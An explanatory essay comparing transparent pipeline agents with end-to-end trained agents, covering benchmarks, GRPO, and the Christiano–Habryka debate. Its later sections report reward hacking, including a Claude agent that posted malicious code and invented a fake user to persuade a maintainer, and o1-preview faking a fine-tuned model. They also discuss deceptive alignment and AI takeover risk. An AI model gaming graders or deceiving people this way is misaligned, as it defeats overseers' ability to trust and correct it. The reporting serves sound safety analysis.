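# Can transparent scaffolded agents stay competitive with end-to-end trained agents?

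## Pipelines, agent loops and end-to-end training

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, running commands, editing files or clicking through a website. The model on its own only takes in text (and often images) and writes text. The software around it, which supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control flow, is called the scaffold, or by many engineers the "harness". In a 2026 study of how much scaffolds matter, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues use the term to include terminal access, rules for shortening a long history, planning prompts, calls to other models and voting over several attempts.

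Builders arrange these parts in two broad styles. In a pipeline, people fix the order of steps in advance and the model fills in each step. An agent loop has a thinner scaffold. The model picks an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from late 2024, makes the same distinction but calls the two styles "workflows" and "agents". It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended tasks where the number of steps can't be predicted.

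In a fully transparent agent, a person can read and check every step and the messages passed between steps. Pipelines come close to this, so they appeal to anyone who has to supervise an agent. The rival approach, end-to-end training, changes a model's weights by rewarding it for the outcome of whole multi-step tasks, so that it learns all its skills together. Nobody chooses the steps of an agent trained this way, so they aren't written down. The question of whether pipelines can keep up with such agents has to be stated carefully, because the two usually differ in more than one respect.

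### Who picks the next step, and what has had training

Agent systems differ in whether human-written code or the model picks the next step. They also differ in training, which may have covered single components, behaviour over whole tasks, or nothing at all. People often confuse these two differences, and the terminology makes this easier. For example, *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) calls the agent loop an "end-to-end, multi-turn reasoning paradigm", which describes only what controls the steps, not how the model was trained.

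The standard agent loop began without any training. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, between one and six worked examples and changed only the set of permitted actions. An ordinary agent chooses from a set $A$ of actions that affect the world, such as a search. ReAct enlarges this set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action from $L$, called a "thought", only adds text to the context from which the model picks its next action. This untrained loop was tested on two simulated tasks against agents that had learned by imitation or reinforcement learning from between a thousand and a hundred thousand task instances. It beat them by 34 percentage points on a text game set in a household and by 10 on a shopping website called WebShop.

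Pipelines can also involve a good deal of training. Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, repairs software in fixed stages. Its makers judged that it already found the right files well enough, so they applied reinforcement learning only to the code-editing stage. They later fine-tuned it on 5,000 recorded agent runs and ran it in an agent loop, where it used skills it had learned in the pipeline.

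| | No training for the task | Single components trained | Behaviour over whole tasks trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code picks the next step | Agentless, a bug-fixing pipeline, with GPT-4o | Kimi-Dev in its pipeline | A pipeline whose steps all learn from one final score |
| The model picks the next step | ReAct with PaLM-540B; SWE-agent, a coding loop, with GPT-4 Turbo | A loop around a model with separately trained skills | Kimi-Dev in a loop (by imitation); agents rewarded for the result of whole runs |

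Here, "end-to-end training" means only training that rewards whole runs. Imitating recorded runs also shapes behaviour over whole tasks, but it doesn't count because it copies steps an earlier agent took.

The boundaries between the rows are also gradual. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) sorts bug-fixing systems by how much freedom they have to choose their steps, and needs three levels: fixed execution, emergent autonomy, and a middle level where people set the stages and the model makes decisions within and across them.

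### One bug report, two designs

A bug in Requests, a Python library for sending web requests, illustrates the difference in control. A user reported that under Python 3.4 the library converted a method name supplied as bytes, `b'GET'`, into the literal text `"b'GET'"`, with the b and the quotation marks included, and the server returned "404 Not Found". The user also identified the line responsible, `method = builtin_str(method)` in `sessions.py`. The bug is one of 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent gets the report and the code, and a program scores its fix by running the project's tests.

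*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage pipeline of localisation, repair and validation. On the Requests bug, the pipeline would run as follows.

1. Localisation. The model sees the bug report and a tree of file names, and lists suspicious files. A text-similarity search proposes others, and the code keeps three. The model then sees only the class and function headers in those files and names the relevant ones, here presumably the `request` function. Finally it reads the code of those functions and names the lines to edit. The pipeline takes four samples of this last answer.
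2. Repair. For each sample the model sees the chosen lines with ten lines of context on either side and writes ten patches, which makes 40.
3. Validation. The model writes 40 candidate tests. The code runs each on the unrepaired library, throws out any that fail to reproduce the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. It then runs the project's existing tests on all the patches and keeps those that break least. Of these it prefers the ones that pass the new test, and it submits the patch that occurs most often.

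Someone reading the log of such a run can check whether `sessions.py` is on the list of three files, whether line 428 is among the edit locations, and whether the test failed before the patch and passed after it. If the final patch is wrong, the reader can find the first stage whose output lacks the right answer. Mistakes within a stage are harder to see. Yang, Wang and colleagues point out that in pipelines these mistakes occur inside long stretches of single-turn reasoning, which makes the model's behaviour hard to monitor.

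*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) prints the full log of an agent loop working on this bug, including every thought, command and output. The agent, running GPT-4 Turbo, used ten commands. It searched for `sessions.py`, opened it, searched inside it for `builtin_str`, jumped to line 428, and inserted a check that decodes bytes into ordinary text. It then created a short script that sends a request with `b'GET'`, ran it, got the status code 200 ("OK"), deleted the script and submitted the fix, which passed the benchmark's tests.

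A reader of that log can find two problems that aren't visible from the passing score. First, the agent began by thinking that it must replicate the bug, but it wrote the script only after making the edit and never ran it on the unrepaired code. The script also prints a success message whatever status code comes back, so the agent's test gave weak evidence that the edit had fixed anything. Second, the agent wrote its own check instead of using `to_native_string`, the helper function in the project developers' own one-line fix. The import of that function, on line 21 of `sessions.py`, was on the agent's screen from its second command. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues note that ignoring existing functions could make code harder to maintain.

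The pipeline would have required the missing test, since its code discards any test that does not first reproduce the bug. It would probably have missed the helper too, because the model is given only the ten lines on either side of line 428, which leaves out line 21. If all 40 patches are bad, the pipeline cannot go back and have the model look at another file.

Both logs are readable, but the loop's log is harder to check. No rule determines where a test or a choice of file will appear in it, so a reader has to read all of it. Ten commands make a short log, but Xia and colleagues complain that agents can take 30 or 40 turns on an issue, which makes it hard to find the turn where things went wrong. A reader also can't tell from either log alone whether the written reasoning is faithful, that is, whether it reflects what actually produced the commands.

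### Learning from outcomes

Training by outcome reward needs a model, a supply of tasks and an automatic check. The model attempts a task, and the check returns one number, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of successful attempts more probable and the text of failed ones less probable. This process repeats over many tasks. For Kimi-Dev's patches, the check was whether the code passed all the real tests for the issue, and format and method earned no reward.

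A success on an easy task should count for less than a success on a hard one, so the program needs a baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without the second model. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives attempt $i$ the advantage

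$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If six of the eight succeed, each success gets only +0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. Training therefore depends on tasks that the model solves some of the time.

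Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. For each token the program maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. The clipping removes any further gain from pushing a probability beyond a small band around its old value. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

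In DeepSeekMath, an attempt was one written solution. For an agent, it is a whole run, including every thought and command. If the Requests run had been part of such training, it would have scored 1, and the good edit and the skipped reproduction would have been reinforced equally. The method is convenient because nobody has to specify what a good step looks like, but it also leaves the steps unchecked.

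Long runs also make the training signal sparse. Yang, Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning for coding agents often became unstable or collapsed once runs went beyond dozens of steps. One remedy, also tested in *DeepSeekMath*, is process supervision, which scores each step. Pipelines suit a similar approach because each stage is a short problem that can have its own check. For instance, Kimi-Dev is rewarded for writing a test that fails on the broken code and passes once the real fix is applied.

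### The benchmarks

Automatic checks also make benchmarks possible, and most of the evidence on this subject comes from six of them.

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench issues that human annotators reviewed to make sure that each is clear and solvable.
- Terminal-Bench sets command-line jobs such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems; version 2.0, which *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes, has 89 of them.
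- GAIA, from Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, asks 466 questions that people find simple but that require browsing, tools and several steps of reasoning.
- BrowseComp asks for short facts that are very hard to find on the web and easy to verify once found.
- OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate ordinary desktop programs on a real operating system.
- WebArena sets tasks on working replicas of websites, among them a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site.

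Interpreting scores on SWE-bench Verified now requires particular caution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that frontier models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

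### Capability cost

The capability gap is the best score an end-to-end trained agent can reach minus the best score a transparent design can reach on the same tasks, with equal model access and budget. The gap is durable if it persists as models improve, and temporary if it closes. Three kinds of published comparison might seem to measure it.

The cleanest comparison runs the same model in different scaffolds. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue subset of SWE-bench. When code retrieved some files and the model wrote a patch in one go, it solved 2.67% of the issues. It solved 11.00% in a loop with a plain command line, and 18.00% in a loop with purpose-built search and editing commands. The scaffold must account for the gap, since the model was the same. But the retrieval system was about as crude as a pipeline can be, and it cost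 13 cents per solved issue, against $1.67 for the best loop. The result compares only these particular scaffolds and doesn't test the effect of training.

Other comparisons set an untrained model in a pipeline against a trained one in a loop, so if the loop wins, nobody can tell whether the loop or the training was responsible. Differences between models can also favor the untrained agent. ReAct beat trained agents in 2022, but it used a 540-billion-parameter model and they used much smaller ones, so the result doesn't prove that training does not help.

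The definition calls for comparing the best available system of each kind. That comparison answers the question because it shows what someone would give up by insisting on a readable agent. Building the best transparent system may well include training its components.

Such comparisons are scarce. SWE-bench has an open leaderboard that mixes all kinds of systems. It also has a separate setting that compares models by running them all in the same simple loop, so that setting includes no pipelines. Entrants to the open leaderboard do not have to disclose how they got their results. Martinez and Franch had to piece together the designs of 80 systems from papers, blog posts and LinkedIn, and they found no description for three entries on each of the two leaderboards they studied. Entrants also rarely have equal access to models, because a laboratory can train its own best model inside its own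 scaffold and outsiders mostly cannot.

Pipelines and agent loops differ in budget as much as in access. Kimi-Dev scores 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified in its pipeline and 48.6% when fine-tuned for a loop, but the pipeline score depends on writing 40 patches and 40 tests per issue and choosing among them. With one patch and one test, the pipeline scored 48.0%. Even then the budgets match only roughly, since a single attempt in a loop may run to many turns.

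A clean comparison between trained and untrained agents is even rarer, because nearly all current models have had some agent training before outside builders use them. Kimi-Dev, for example, was trained on about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text containing reasoning and agent-style interaction, repeated four times, before its makers trained it for the pipeline. A pipeline built today on a commercial model inherits whatever the model's maker taught it about using tools and recovering from errors. In most recent results, "untrained" can only mean that the scaffold's builder added no further training.

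## The case that transparent modular agents can keep up

Defenders of transparent agents claim that an agent whose steps people can read is less dangerous than an equally capable agent whose steps they can't. They also claim that readable agents can become just as capable as unreadable ones. Either claim could be true without the other, and defenders have argued more fully for the one about safety.

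### Why a readable agent would be safer

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano (2023), who earlier led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), makes the safety claim for what he calls language model agents. These agents consist of calls to a language model, each of which does a task people can understand and passes on its result in a form they can read. His example is AutoGPT, a 2023 program that has a model prompt itself towards a goal. His argument depends on nobody having optimised the whole system for its results. The steps don't have to come in a fixed order, since AutoGPT is an agent loop.

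Such an agent chooses each step using the model's prediction of how highly a human would rate it, so nobody has to turn the goal into a measurable score. Better scaffolds also let developers reach a given capability with a weaker model. This matters to Christiano because he ties the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while holding other aims, to the complexity of the model that developers optimise end to end. When people have split a task into parts they understand, they can more easily tell what the system is doing and why. They can also intervene in more places, for instance by rewriting a plan or adding a check between two stages.

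The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini went further in an essay of the same year. Their "language agent" keeps its beliefs, goals and plans as sentences in a file, and the scaffold fixes how the model uses them. They take their main example from Smallville, a simulated town whose characters record what they see, draw general conclusions from these records and write a plan for each day. They argue that this design eases three familiar problems:

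- Misspecified rewards. Researchers once rewarded a simulated robot for the height of the underside of a red Lego brick, hoping that it would stack the brick on a blue one. It learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can simply be told to stack them.
- Goals that generalise badly. An agent rewarded for opening chests with keys went on collecting keys when there were few chests left to open. A language agent knows that spare keys are useless.
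- Uninterpretability. Anyone can open the file and read the plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then apply these gains to an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2021 broke the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a chain of conditional probabilities.

| Each step assumes the ones above it | Carlsmith | Modest reduction | Large reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than similarly capable unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
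| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.325 |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 1.9% | about 0.05% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judge that language agents lower two of the probabilities "very substantially" and one "moderately". The sizes of the reductions in the table are assumed. In one case, "very substantially" means by a half and "moderately" means by a quarter. In the other, they mean by nine tenths and by a half. The figures also include a guess about how widely developers will adopt language agents.

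They answer the worry that the underlying model might have goals of its own by saying that nobody tells the model its outputs are controlling an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. That premise is dated, because developers now train models specifically to act as agents. Christiano himself said in November 2026 that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

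The safety claim therefore depends on where an agent's goals come from. If the scaffold supplies them as written instructions, people can read and change them. If training has selected a model for getting results, its goals may lie in the weights, where nobody can read them. Using such a model inside a scaffold creates a problem, because a model with hidden goals may have a reason to misreport its thinking in the messages that people read.

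The research organisation Ought, in *The spectrum* (2022), had already distinguished similarly between supervising outcomes and supervising process. Outcome supervision adjusts a system according to how well its results score. Process supervision means checking whether each step is sensible. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope on the basis of process, because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold.

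Ought's example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The process clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each one studied a relevant population, whether it was a randomised trial and how biased it might be. It discards the papers that fail these checks, combines the rest, and broadens the question if none remain. People can demonstrate and correct each of these short tasks, so developers can train a component for each without scoring the final answer. Ought calls this "safety by construction" because the system has no outcome measure to game.

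### Why it might be as capable

Process supervision also has a direct advantage in capability on some tasks. Outcome training needs scores that are hard or impossible to get for a forecast several decades ahead, or for the long-run effects of a policy. A system built from well-judged short steps could still work there. This advantage matters little for coding or web search, where results are easy to test. Ought also concedes that, on any single metric, a developer could almost always do better by starting with a sensible decomposition and training the whole system end to end. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already replaced structured ones.

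The main argument that scaffolded agents can compete on tasks that are easy to score is that extra computation at the time of use can substitute for training. A scaffold can have a model reason at greater length, make several attempts or check its own work. In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader argued that training costs so much more than use that even a scaffold that uses a lot of computation might match a larger or better-trained system at a competitive price.

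Some simple arithmetic shows when this holds. Suppose that training an agent costs $T$ and that it then costs $c_t$ per task, while an equally good scaffold around an untrained model costs $c_s$ per task. Over $n$ tasks the scaffold is cheaper as long as

$$n\,(c_s - c_t) < T.$$

If training an agent costs ten million dollars and a scaffold costs one dollar more per task than the trained agent, the scaffold is cheaper overall for the first ten million tasks. That favours scaffolds for rare and specialised work, and training for work done at huge scale.

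Matching a trained agent's performance is the hard part, and a scaffold can try to do it by sampling several attempts and selecting the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, that is 89%. But attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, and the scaffold still has to identify a successful one. Kimi-Dev's pipeline gained about 12 percentage points from sampling and selection. A trained agent can also make repeated attempts, so extra computation closes the gap only where the scaffold benefits more from it or where nobody has paid for the training.

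The same reader pointed to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by reading a text description of the game and writing code. It did much better than AutoGPT, and removing parts of its scaffold made it worse. For many tasks, the reader expected someone to build a clumsy scaffold that works passably before a trained agent does well. The reader found it plausible that this head start would mostly disappear at some level of capability, but also quite plausible that it would stay non-trivial for a while.

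Christiano also argues that agents may improve quickly because they have been neglected. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered for performance, then small further investments would bring large gains. He calls this an "overhang" and guesses that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because the easy improvements would already be used up, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day. Neglect is therefore a reason to expect rapid improvement in scaffolds only for a while. He also expected general-purpose agent designs to lose out to patient work on particular products, which favours specialist scaffolds.

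Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods using more computation keep overtaking systems with human knowledge built in, is a longer-term worry for transparent agents. Defenders of transparency can answer that transparent designs may use more computation too. Language models could propose many readable scaffolds for a program to test. This search might even be efficient, because it would skip designs that make no sense to a person. Developers could also accept some loss of performance to keep the result readable. This research programme is plausible, but it doesn't show that the loss would be small.

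### Christiano's forecasts

Christiano made his technical expectations more definite in the comments, in reply to Oliver Habryka, who expected more end-to-end training to be the fastest route to capable agents. Christiano forecast that:

- end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy", probably smaller than those from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers;
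- the gap between a model's immediate answer and what it can do with chain of thought (reasoning written out step by step), tools and decomposition would continue to grow;
- there was a 50% chance that "context-hiding decomposition" would obviously improve performance by about as much as chain of thought does;
- models trained end to end on task performance would still use "superficially human-comprehensible reasoning steps", break tasks into comprehensible pieces and use human interfaces for tools.

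Context-hiding decomposition means giving each model call only its own part of the problem. In Agentless, for example, the repair stage shows the model a few lines around the suspected bug.

The claim that transparent agents can stay competitive rests mostly on Christiano's forecast that end-to-end optimisation would add little, so an agent would lose little by going without it. He offered this as a guess, based on the observation that models seemed to have learned chain of thought almost entirely by copying human reasoning, with no new strategies from reinforcement learning. He also forecast that trained agents would leave readable steps, as transparent agents do, which would make the choice of design less important. But he qualified this forecast with the word "superficially", and he expected chain of thought to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty as models became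 able to answer them without it.

He also guessed that human-level AI would not be competitive if it relied on chain of thought alone, without further training. His plan was to use chain of thought and decomposition to get better answers, then distil them by training the model to produce such answers directly. He favoured doing this with process-based reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on an overseer's evaluation of a proposed action, not on its consequences. He thought this might cut the probability of a fatal lack of competitiveness by 30% compared with distilling by imitation, but he still saw a good chance that it would fall short. His position is that training on judged steps might replace much of the training on results, which is a narrower claim than that people can hand-write agents as good as trained ones.

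OpenAI's o1 and o3 models challenge this position, because reinforcement learning appeared to be a large part of what made them capable. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post written when o3 was new, objects to that use of reinforcement learning and accepts fine-tuning only where it doesn't dramatically raise capabilities. In the discussion that followed, the poster defended "compositional" systems on safety grounds. In these systems, ordinary software uses written reasoning and tools to get more out of a plain language model. The poster did not defend their competitiveness, agreeing that they would probably be much weaker than systems with reinforcement learning and welcoming this as a way to slow progress.

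A machine-learning researcher on the other side of the discussion proposed a thought experiment in which developers train a large model to answer arithmetic problems directly, and a small one by rewarding written working that ends in the right answer. If the two become equally accurate, the small model's method is probably visible in its working, while the large model's is hidden in its weights. Developers could check this by corrupting the working and seeing whether the answers get worse. The thought experiment turns Christiano's preference for weaker models with more visible reasoning into an argument for outcome training.

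### Reward hacking in 2023 and 2026

Developers score models on proxies, such as passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines reward hacking as a strategy that scores highly on the proxy but is not the intended behaviour. In 2023, Christiano wrote that language model agents looked able to reach human-level usefulness before any serious form of reward hacking appeared.

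Christiano's tone was very different when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). In Field's summary, training gives models an incentive to score highly instead of teaching them to help people, and they are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had been evaluating. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, then invented a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. In an interview the same month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk of takeover within a year nearer to 10% than 1%. In Patel's summary, he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help only for the next few generations of models.

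Christiano's 2023 expectation looks wrong as a forecast about AI agents in general. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) cites developers' own reports of reward hacking in recent frontier models, and real-world incidents that it has caused. But Christiano was considering agents that pursue goals through steps humans approve, with no measurable target to game. Developers went on to train models heavily on measurable targets, and nearly all the cases collected in *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* come from models with extensive reinforcement learning. In one case, OpenAI's o1-preview had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. It copied the reference model and added random noise to make the copy look fine-tuned. The record therefore fits Christiano's warning about training on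 outcomes, but provides little evidence about agents built without such training.

Scaffolded agents can hack rewards too. Another reader of the 2023 post warned that if one agent proposes actions and a second scores them, the first may exploit the scorer's mistakes. Christiano likewise noted that a system can hack rewards without reinforcement learning, for example by planning against a model that judges it. A pipeline that writes 40 patches and keeps those that pass its tests creates a mild selection pressure for patches that exploit flaws in the tests. The extra computation that makes scaffolds competitive therefore brings back some of the risk they were meant to avoid. Builders who start from a current commercial model also inherit the effects of its maker's outcome training, so the model may already have learned to game graders.

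## The case that end-to-end training wins

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that researchers' attempts to build their own knowledge of a problem into AI systems have repeatedly failed in the long run. Most computer-chess specialists worked on programs that used human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical models beat entries with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn what to look for replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

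Sutton writes that in each case the built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from an approach that could use far more computation. He blames a habit of designing as if computing power were fixed. Its price keeps falling, so a design that suits today's budget is soon the wrong one. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

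A pipeline such as Agentless builds in a human idea of how to fix a bug. If Sutton is right, such a design should help while models are weak and hold them back later, so the capability gap would last and probably grow. But his essay argues from a handful of histories and doesn't say when such designs start to hurt. Vision networks also kept convolution, a human design that applies the same small detector across the whole image. And a pipeline that writes 40 patches and picks one is itself doing a search. The lesson therefore counts more against steps that people have chosen than against scaffolds in general.

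### Habryka's reply to Christiano

Oliver Habryka took a similar view of language model agents in his 2023 exchange with Christiano, writing that AutoGPT "does not actually work". He separated good prompting, which gets a model to think more productively, from "factored cognition", in which a program hands a sub-problem to a fresh model call and passes the answer back up. He had been looking for a while for a task where factored cognition beat good prompting, and he knew of none except tasks picked to suit it.

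Habryka accepted another reader's suggestion of Voyager, the Minecraft agent, as a good example. But he wondered whether such scaffolds existed mainly because outsiders could not train the models themselves. He guessed that if OpenAI wanted to solve the same problem, it would do a lot of reinforcement learning and then add a simpler scaffold that mattered little to the result.

He expected developers to train agents in complicated, game-like environments to teach them long-term planning. He thought this would improve performance a lot, while Christiano expected only a marginal improvement. He also expected planning to move inside the model, and thought training on human ratings already encouraged this by favouring short answers. As a result, he expected written reasoning to become less faithful. He also thought, with less confidence, that the code agents write for sub-problems would become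 less readable. He called end-to-end training "among the worst ways AI could develop" for anyone hoping to align it. He disagreed with Christiano mostly about which kind of agent would be more capable.

Habryka's forecast about training has held up well, as the research agents described below show. His forecast about planning is harder to judge because those agents still write out their reasoning and use ordinary search and browsing tools, much as Christiano predicted.

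### What fixed stages lose

Neither Sutton nor Habryka explains in detail why a sequence of sensible steps should do worse than a trained agent. One reason is that errors compound. If a pipeline has $n$ stages, all of them necessary, and each independently gets its part right with probability $p$, the whole succeeds with probability $p^n$. Six stages at 95% give

$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74.$$

To reach 95% overall, each stage would have to be right about 99.1% of the time. Checks between stages help a good deal. If a check after every stage repairs half the errors, each stage is effectively 97.5% reliable, and the pipeline succeeds about 86% of the time.

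The same arithmetic applies to agent loops, which usually take more steps. An agent that took 23 steps at 95% each and never repaired a mistake would succeed only 31% of the time. It would have to repair roughly three quarters of its mistakes to match the six-stage pipeline without checks. Mistakes in real research do less damage than this calculation assumes, since a useless search mostly wastes time and the agent can search again. Success therefore depends on how well a system recovers from errors, and a fixed pipeline recovers only from those its designers foresaw.

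Training on whole runs can directly teach a model to recover from failures. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Huawei, gives the examples of a query that returns junk, a site that blocks access and a price that changes during the work. A model trained only to imitate recorded runs gets little practice at recovery, because during training it always continues from someone else's correct steps and never from its own mistakes. A pipeline's designer can write retry rules, but only for the kinds of failure they anticipate.

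Pipelines also lose information between stages. That is why the pipeline would probably have missed the existing helper function in the Requests example. The general point has a short mathematical form. Let $X$ be everything an early stage has read, $M$ the message it passes on, and $A$ the right answer. If later stages see only $M$, then

$$I(A;M) \le I(A;X),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nothing done to $M$ afterwards can bring back what the early stage left out, unless a later stage can return to the source. Take Ought's literature review on iron supplements. Suppose that the stage that reads the papers records the population and whether the trial was randomised, and the final stage turns out to need the dose. Putting a stronger model in the final stage won't help. So as models improve, the messages between stages may become the main limit on what a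 pipeline can do. Those short messages are also what makes the pipeline easy to read.

Trained agents also have to discard information, because a model can take in only so much text at once. But a trained agent can choose what to discard during the run, when it has more information about what the task requires, while a pipeline's designer has to choose before seeing the task. The agent in *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025), for instance, gets a warning when its memory is too full and uses a clean-up tool to choose what to keep. Hiding context is not always a loss, however. Li and colleagues note that handing detailed work to separate components keeps the planning model's view of a long task clean and coherent.

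The remaining problem is that parts tuned one at a time are not tuned for the final result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer must choose between two search components for a research pipeline:

| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of returned pages that are relevant | 90% | 50% |
| Tasks in which it finds the decisive page | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that the writing stage then uses that page correctly | 90% | 80% |
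| Tasks answered correctly | 54% | 64% |

A developer who scores the search stage on the relevance of its pages will choose A, while one who scores final answers will choose B. B is the better system because the writing stage can ignore irrelevant pages but can't use a page it never receives.

Li and colleagues make this objection to step-by-step preference tuning, which trains a model at each step on pairs of outputs with one marked as better. This can teach a model which search query looks better at that step, but it cannot trace a wrong final answer back to a poor early query. Developers also have to decide on the list of steps before they can collect the comparisons, so any flaws in the list carry over into the training.

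The objection is weak if developers train all of a pipeline's stages on one final score. Li and colleagues judged in 2025 that training a whole system of cooperating components this way was not yet practical, so most researchers trained a single planning model connected directly to a few tools.

### Kimi-Researcher

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes one such model, which the company released in June 2025 for web research. The model has three tools: a search engine that runs several queries in parallel, a text browser, and a program for running code. On an average task, it takes 23 reasoning steps and explores more than 200 web addresses.

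Each step starts from a state $s_t$. The first state, $s_0$, contains the system prompt, descriptions of the tools and the user's question. From the state the model writes a thought and an action,

$$s_t \rightarrow (\text{think}_t,\ \text{action}_t),$$

where the action is either a tool call or a decision to finish. If it is a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, and a component called the context manager builds the next state:

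$$s_{t+1} = \text{context manager}(s_t,\ \text{think}_t,\ \text{tool result}_t).$$

This is the ReAct loop with managed memory. The context manager lets the model keep important information and drop documents it no longer needs, so a run that could otherwise fill the context window within 10 rounds can go past 50. In an early test, a model trained with context management used 30% more rounds and performed better.

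Moonshot AI generated the training tasks automatically. Some were impossible, or at least much slower, to solve without a particular tool, so that the model would learn when to use each one. Others called for long reasoning. A filter removed ambiguous and trivial questions and pairs with wrong answers. The model was then trained mainly with REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of the GRPO method. REINFORCE raises the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that the action receives:

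$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i\, \nabla \log \pi(\text{action}_i \mid s_i)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an action, $R_i$ is the reward for step $i$, and $T$ is the number of steps in the run. The reward depends only on the outcome. In a successful run, step $i$ receives

$$R_i = r \times \gamma^{\,T-i},$$

where $r$ is the reward for the outcome and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Take $\gamma = 0.95$ as an illustration, with $r = 1$. In a success that took 10 steps, the first action earns $0.95^9 \approx 0.63$. In a success that took 20 steps, it earns $0.95^{19} \approx 0.38$. The last action earns 1 in both. Openings that lead to short successes therefore get more reinforcement, and the model learns to work efficiently without anyone telling it which steps to cut.

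Under the same formula with $\gamma = 0.95$, one extra step lowers the reward of every earlier action by 5%. If failures earn nothing, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time gains from adding a verification step only if that step raises its success rate above about 63%. A person supervising the agent might well want the check for a smaller gain, and a pipeline can require it.

Moonshot AI reported that its model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects, rose from 8.6% to 26.9% almost entirely through end-to-end training. With four attempts per question, the model answered 40.17% of the questions correctly at least once. The rise is hard to reconcile with Christiano's forecast, and it is better evidence for training than most comparisons between agents because it compares the same model before and after training.

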